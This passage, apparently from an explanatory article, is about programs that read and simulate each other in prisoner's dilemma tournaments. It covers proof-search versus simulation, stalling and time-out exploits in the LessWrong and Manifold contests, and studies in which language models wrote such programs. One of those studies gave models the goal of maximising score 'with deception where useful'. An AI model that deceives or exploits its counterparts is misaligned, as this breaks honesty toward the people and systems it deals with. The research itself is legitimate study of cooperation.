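No real program can consult such an oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that reflective oracles are not computable, but that at least one is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach its answers. There is no general way to tell when a guess is close enough. A program with a deadline would have to act on some guess anyway.

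### A grounded simulator against a proof searcher

Players who don't coordinate may choose different methods, so a grounded simulator may play against DUPOC. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the two cooperate if neither has a time limit. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, because it either grounds on cooperation or copies what it sees. So the simulator cooperates if there is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

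The simulator's random numbers cause no difficulty, because the proof shows cooperation both when the simulator grounds and when it doesn't. The argument also holds when ε is zero. DUPOC never runs the simulator, so a plain simulator would not start a regress either.

Oesterheld proves similar results for PrudentBot and for CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. PrudentBot needs one adjustment. A grounded simulator cooperates with a fixed defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot must accept a partner that defects against a fixed defector with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and PrudentBot requires a 95% probability of defection, PrudentBot defects, and the simulator copies the defection unless it grounds.

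#### What a budget changes

The argument relies on the simulator copying DUPOC's action whenever DUPOC cooperates. A simulator with a budget of b steps does this only if DUPOC answers within b steps. To get that answer, it has to run DUPOC's entire search up to the first valid proof.

The search in the code above is extremely slow. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about a trillion texts of up to six characters. A simulator limited to a trillion steps would run out at about that point, even if checking each text took only one step. If the shortest suitable proof had 1,000 characters, the search could go through around 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts before reaching it. DUPOC's limit is measured in characters and the simulator's in steps, so the two can be badly mismatched even when both look generous.

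What happens next depends on the simulator's default:

- If the simulator defaults to defection, it defects unless it grounds. There is then no proof that it always cooperates, so DUPOC defects too, and the payoffs are the same as when a grounded simulator meets a fixed defector.
- If the simulator defaults to cooperation, the slow search helps. DUPOC can return "defect" only after it has tried every text, which takes more than b steps. The simulator therefore always cooperates, and this has a short proof that doesn't need Löb's theorem. If DUPOC has room for that proof, both programs cooperate. But a staller can exploit the same default and get 5.

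Even in the second case, DUPOC has to finish its own search before the match can end. Oesterheld had earlier raised the amount of computation needed for proof search as a possible obstacle. Critch and colleagues reply that DUPOC doesn't have to try texts in alphabetical order. Two copies of DUPOC that tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second.

A programmer could likewise put a proof about grounded simulators at the top of the list. If the simulator has a budget and defaults to defection, the proof would also have to show that DUPOC finds and checks this same proof within b steps. The simulator would then need to simulate only a short computation, at a nesting depth of 1. But a fixed list works only for the kinds of partner the programmer foresaw, and DUPOC would still have to search for a proof about any other partner.

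## What happened when people and language models wrote such programs under a time limit?

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong for programs that could read each other's source code. Its discussion thread produced MimicBot, the early version of the grounded simulator. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, and every program played every other program once. A program received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Anything else, such as a crash or an endless loop, counted as no answer:

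| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Program defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Program gives no answer** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that failed to answer got the score it would have gotten for cooperating, while its opponent got the score it would have gotten against a defector. A program therefore always scored higher by defecting than by failing to answer, and it scored no higher when its opponent hung than when its opponent defected. Fortnow's rule would have rewarded programs that could make their opponents hang.

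A reader noticed a gap in the scoring rules before the tournament began. A defector gets 1 point whether its opponent defects or hangs, but the opponent gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for hanging. A player who only wants points has no reason to make a defecting opponent hang, but the prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, was for the highest score, so lowering a rival's score could help. Mennen expected the effect to be too small to cause trouble.

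### The nine-second pause

The tournament had 21 entries. At least six simulated their opponents, judging by entrants' and readers' comments on Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013).

An entrant called Quinn exploited the time limit with a program that cooperated with programs that always cooperate, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected. This left the program enough time to answer in its own match. An opponent could barely finish if it simulated the program once, and would run out of time if it did so twice. HonoreDB's program began by running its opponent twice against a disguised defector. This took 18 seconds against Quinn's program, so HonoreDB's program timed out and got 0.

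Quinn reasoned that anyone who ran the program twice would find out that it defects and would defect too, giving each player 1 point. With the pause, Quinn still got 1 point but the other player got none. Quinn later had doubts, because HonoreDB's entry had cooperated with another program that defected in every match. If it would have cooperated with Quinn's program too, Quinn scored 2 points fewer because of the pause.

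Here the pause used up the tournament's own time limit, and under the rules the result was worth no more than mutual defection. The stalling described earlier instead triggers a default of cooperation and then exploits it. Another reader proposed a "Hawkbot" that would wait 9.999 seconds before defecting, but admitted misreading the payoffs when others pointed out that it could get at most 1 point from an opponent that hung.

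Quinn also prepared for opponents that might delete the pause from the code before running it. The program included a clock check that could succeed only if someone had deleted the pause.

### Timers that defected

Several simulators used a timer. They ran the opponent in one thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the others, and tracked the time in another. If the simulation took too long, they stopped it and defected, as BudgetBot does. The four longest entries all used threads. Against Quinn's program, a timer gained a simulator 1 point, because defecting scored 1 point more than failing to answer.

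One reader, who never submitted a program, posted a plan with two defaults for simulations that run too long. The plan first runs the opponent against a simple defector. If the opponent is slow even there, the plan defects "for both your sakes", because such an opponent will probably have trouble with a complicated program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against a MimicBot. The reader leaned towards cooperating if this second test timed out, because two MimicBots with a small ε can take a long time without stalling on purpose. A program that does stall on purpose could still exploit the second default if it answered quickly in the first test, which isn't hard because it can read which program it is facing.

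Another reader considered writing a program that would loop forever whenever the opponent's code was very short. Such short code probably meant that a longer program was running a test, and the loop would hang that longer program. But in a real match against a short program, looping would forfeit the reader's own points.

### What the scores show

The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Another participant later ran the whole tournament 100 more times:

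| Entry | What it did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | chose at random, 50% each | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | chose at random, 50% each | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | simulated with a timer | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated with a timer | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | paused, then usually defected | 33 | 37.08 |
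| So8res | simulated with a timer | 33 | 32.93 |
| nshepperd | simulated with a timer, but had a bug | 25 | 26.55 |
| HonoreDB | simulated twice | 23 | 26.43 |

The original ranking was mostly luck. Three entrants submitted identical programs that always cooperated, and the programs scored 24, 26 and 28. In the reruns their averages were within 0.1 of each other, and Quinn's program came first.

The pause doesn't explain that result, because it could lower other programs' scores but not raise Quinn's own. Quinn's program defected against everyone except the three cooperators, and selbram's, which came second in the reruns, defected in every match of the original tournament. Defection did well because so many opponents played randomly or cooperated unconditionally. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40, more than the winner did.

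The scores also don't show whether simulation works under a time limit. Three of the four programs with timers did well, but selbram's never cooperated, and selbram had expected far more MimicBots and mutual cooperation. The weak results had causes unrelated to time limits. The entry by nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code, and HonoreDB had cut most of the features from an entry that kept failing on the tournament's system. Many entrants barely knew Scheme. One who submitted a program that always cooperated had tested more complex designs in Python but could not translate them in time.

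One reader proposed banning timers and threads and taking a point from each player when either program failed to answer. Quinn's trick would then have lowered Quinn's score by 2 points each time it worked. Another reader asked about using a language in which every program is sure to stop, an approach similar to Tennenholtz's solution. A third objected that programs in such a language could not simulate arbitrary opponents, which many entrants wanted to do.

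The prize encouraged spite, since taking a point from a rival helps a player who only needs to finish first. Some readers wanted to reward every entrant according to score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* lists Mennen's tournament among its examples and also discusses how to reward entrants.

### A built-in time limit

A second LessWrong tournament in 2014, with a different organiser, used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches of 100 rounds. Programs could run each other's code but not read it. A program running a simulation chose the opponent that the simulated program faced and the history of earlier rounds. The organiser supplied a function that ran a simulation for a chosen time and then returned either an action or no answer. Each program had five seconds per round, and one that ran out of time counted as defecting.

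The fixed number of rounds gave programs a new way to end the regress. One entrant described a program that works as follows:

- If either player has ever defected, defect.
- In round 98, simulate what the opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players cooperate until then. If it would defect, or if the simulation times out, defect.
- Otherwise, cooperate.

Two copies of this program finish quickly because the nesting depth is 1. In round 98 each simulates the other in a later round, where the program no longer simulates anything. Both players get 300 points. A player who planned to defect only in the last round would face defection from round 98 on and get at most 294. The default of defection does no harm between copies because they never use it.

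#### The nested-timer bug

While testing an entry, a participant wrote a joke opponent called TrollBot. TrollBot simulated the program it was facing against MirrorBot, one of the organiser's sample programs, for up to ten milliseconds and played the opposite of that program's move. If the simulation returned no move in that time, TrollBot cooperated. To the participant's surprise, it beat another sample program, SmarterMirrorBot, by 500 points to 0.

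MirrorBot is a plain simulator, so running it against itself never ends. SmarterMirrorBot adds a time limit of ten milliseconds and cooperates if the limit expires. TrollBot's simulation should therefore have run out of time, and TrollBot should have cooperated, for 300 points each. Instead, the following happened:

```
TrollBot starts timer 1 and runs SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot
    SmarterMirrorBot starts timer 2 and runs MirrorBot against MirrorBot
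        the two MirrorBots simulate each other without end
    timer 1 goes off, but the code for timer 2 catches the signal
    SmarterMirrorBot gets "no answer", so it returns cooperate
TrollBot receives "cooperate" and defects
```

The organiser's time-limit function caught every kind of error signal, including those from outer timers. Timer 1 had started slightly earlier, so it went off first, and the inner function handled that signal as its own. SmarterMirrorBot then returned its default before timer 2 could go off. In the real match, SmarterMirrorBot's simulation of TrollBot produced no answer that would have warned it, so SmarterMirrorBot cooperated in every round and got nothing.

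Another participant traced the fault and proposed a repair, but warned that the result would still depend on which of two nearly simultaneous timers went off first. TrollBot's author had also written in a code comment that the program should defect after a time-out, but the code made it cooperate. With the default corrected, TrollBot no longer did unusually well. It had averaged 1,575 points against the sample programs, almost a third of them from the match that the bug decided.

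#### Using a time-out as a test

A time-out can also reveal whether an opponent simulates its partner. The entry DavidMonRoBot ran its opponent, under a time limit, against TimeoutBot, a program built to use up the time. Opponents that simulated their partner got stuck, and DavidMonRoBot played tit for tat against them. Against opponents that still answered, it simulated several rounds ahead and looked for the most profitable moves. It spent only a few hundred milliseconds on this, so that programs simulating it would be less likely to time out.

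TwoFacedTit used a similar test, running its opponent against MirrorBot for ten milliseconds. If the opponent didn't answer in time, TwoFacedTit cooperated. Otherwise, it played tit for tat and defected in the last round. Both programs cooperated more with opponents that seemed able to predict a defection.

The test could misclassify an opponent. SimpleTFTseerBot simulated the last round during earlier rounds, but in the last round it just cooperated if nobody had defected. DavidMonRoBot would therefore classify it as a non-simulator in that round and defect. SimpleTFTseerBot's simulation in round one predicted this defection, so it defected from the start, and the two programs defected against each other for the rest of the match. DavidMonRoBot's author also found that only three of its ten opponents never simulated, and thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

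#### The result

Eleven programs took part. The organiser had entered both an old version of one person's program and its replacement. In each run, all the programs played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest repeated this until one program or a tie remained. The organiser did 1,000 runs. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first overall, ahead of VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TatForTit.

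In 963 of the 1,000 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the final and cooperated throughout. All three simulated their opponents to check whether defecting would bring punishment, and cooperated if so. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting near the end of its matches. But most of the programs were deterministic, so the runs mainly repeated the same few matches and are weak evidence of how these designs would do against other opponents.

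Time-outs did less damage here than in a one-shot game because a program could fall back on tit for tat. Against this fallback, an opponent that stalls and defects gains 5 points in one round and faces defection in the next. Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move instead of playing a fixed default, so an opponent cannot make it cooperate by being slow.

### Disqualifying slow programs

*Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a tournament hosted on the prediction-market site Manifold for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each match had between 1 and 100 games, and programs could read and run each other's code. If a program took more than one second to answer, it lost the whole tournament, and the organiser restarted the tournament without it.

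The organiser removed eight of the 62 submissions before play began, mostly for changing variables that other programs shared. Twelve more dropped out during play. One of these was out, in the organiser's words, for "daring to simulate bot 42", and most of the others had errors in their code.

A simulator by the participant Multicore won with 85 points. A program with a fixed list of replies to particular opponents came second with 80. Only the winner beat the 84 points that each of the 42 remaining programs would have scored if all had always cooperated. It also came first in Multicore's average over 100 reruns, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Four entries, including the winner, cooperated only with certain programs, but Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without the points they gained that way.

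The winner avoided the regress by simulating its opponent with the source code of tit for tat in place of its own. If the opponent simulated its partner, it would therefore run tit for tat, which returns a move immediately. The winner ran three simulations to find what the opponent would do now, after one defection, and after two defections. If the opponent would cooperate now but defect in the other two cases, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, except against itself.

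A partner can defeat such a test by treating tit for tat's text differently from the winner's. Multicore's entry was private until the tournament ended, so nobody could prepare for its exact text. Some opponents tried to detect simulation by looking for traces of the organiser's function for running code, so Multicore wrote a separate one.

The winner cooperated if a simulation crashed, but it didn't limit how long a simulation could run. An opponent that took 0.4 seconds to answer would have stayed within its own one-second limit but used 1.2 seconds of the winner's time, which would have disqualified the winner. Two public entries seem to have attempted something like this. Each contained an instruction to wait 750 milliseconds, which would have disqualified the winner if it had actually paused the program. In JavaScript, however, that instruction schedules a later task and lets the program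 continue immediately.

For a second tournament, Manifold replaced disqualification with payoffs and supplied a simulation function with a time limit. The rules of the four tournaments gave players different reasons to make an opponent time out:

| Tournament | Time limit | Program that times out gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013 | 10 seconds | 2 or 0, as if it had cooperated | 0 or 1, as if facing a defector |
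| LessWrong, 2014 | 5 seconds per round | 5 or 1, as if it had defected | 0 or 1, as if facing a defector |
| Manifold, first | 1 second | removal from the tournament | a restart without that program |
| Manifold, second | 1 second | 0 | 3 |

In the second Manifold tournament, a player scored 3 points if its opponent timed out, the same as for defecting against a cooperator and more than the 2 points for mutual cooperation. A player could therefore score more by making a willing cooperator time out than by cooperating with it.

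Simulation also became much less reliable. The new set-up ran each program in a separate process, which made the tournament at least a hundred times slower by Multicore's estimate. Simulations of very simple programs regularly took more than 200 milliseconds, and five such attempts would use up the whole second. An entrant who simulated opponents would have needed a good default for when the simulation didn't finish, even against opponents that answered at once.

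### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python function to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each function received the opponent's current code as text. The models then saw the results and the code, and wrote new functions, for ten versions in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three goals: maximising the score, doing so cooperatively, and doing so with deception where useful.

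The instructions suggested parsing the opponent's code, which breaks it into parts without running it, and included no tool for running it under a time limit. The paper does not report whether any function ran its opponent, and it does not state a time limit or a payoff for a function that fails to halt. Its results therefore can't show how often such programs would have timed out or which defaults the models would have chosen.

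The models moved away from the kind of program that causes the regress. Their functions used the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the functions became simpler, ending up as variants of tit for tat. The models still responded to each other, but mostly between versions, when each could study its opponent's previous function. That text was already fixed, so studying it could not start an endless chain of calls.

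One function, written for the Coin Game, came close to simulation. In this game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The model copied the movement rule from its opponent's previous function into its own. For each possible move, the new function used the copied rule to work out the opponent's reply, and it then chose the move with the best result. This always finishes because the copied rule never uses the other player's code. The prediction can be wrong if the opponent has since changed its rule.

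In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner loosened the exact-copy test by asking another model, DeepSeek-V3, for functions that cooperate with similar programs. Two independently written functions played 20 rounds in each of ten runs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round.

That looks like a fix for the exact-copy program's fragility, but the instructions also suggested a fallback if the comparison was inconclusive, such as tit for tat, cooperating in the first round, or defecting if unsure. Two functions that both fell back on tit for tat would cooperate without finding any similarity, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the comparison from that of the fallback. The instructions mentioned running time only in asking that the analysis be "reasonably efficient".

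A language model can also predict a program's behaviour by reading it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. Reading avoids nested calls, but it introduces errors that a completed simulation of a deterministic program would not. Because the partner always cooperated, the test didn't include the harder case in which each program's action depends on a prediction of the other's.

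*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies learning players whose "programs" are lists of numbers, so the question of halting doesn't arise. In the simplest model, each player chooses one number, and a player's probability of cooperating is calculated from their own number plus γ times the other's. This takes only one calculation because each action depends on the other player's number rather than the other's action. Players who start near even odds of cooperating and adjust their numbers to raise their own payoffs move towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold, which is 3/7 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.
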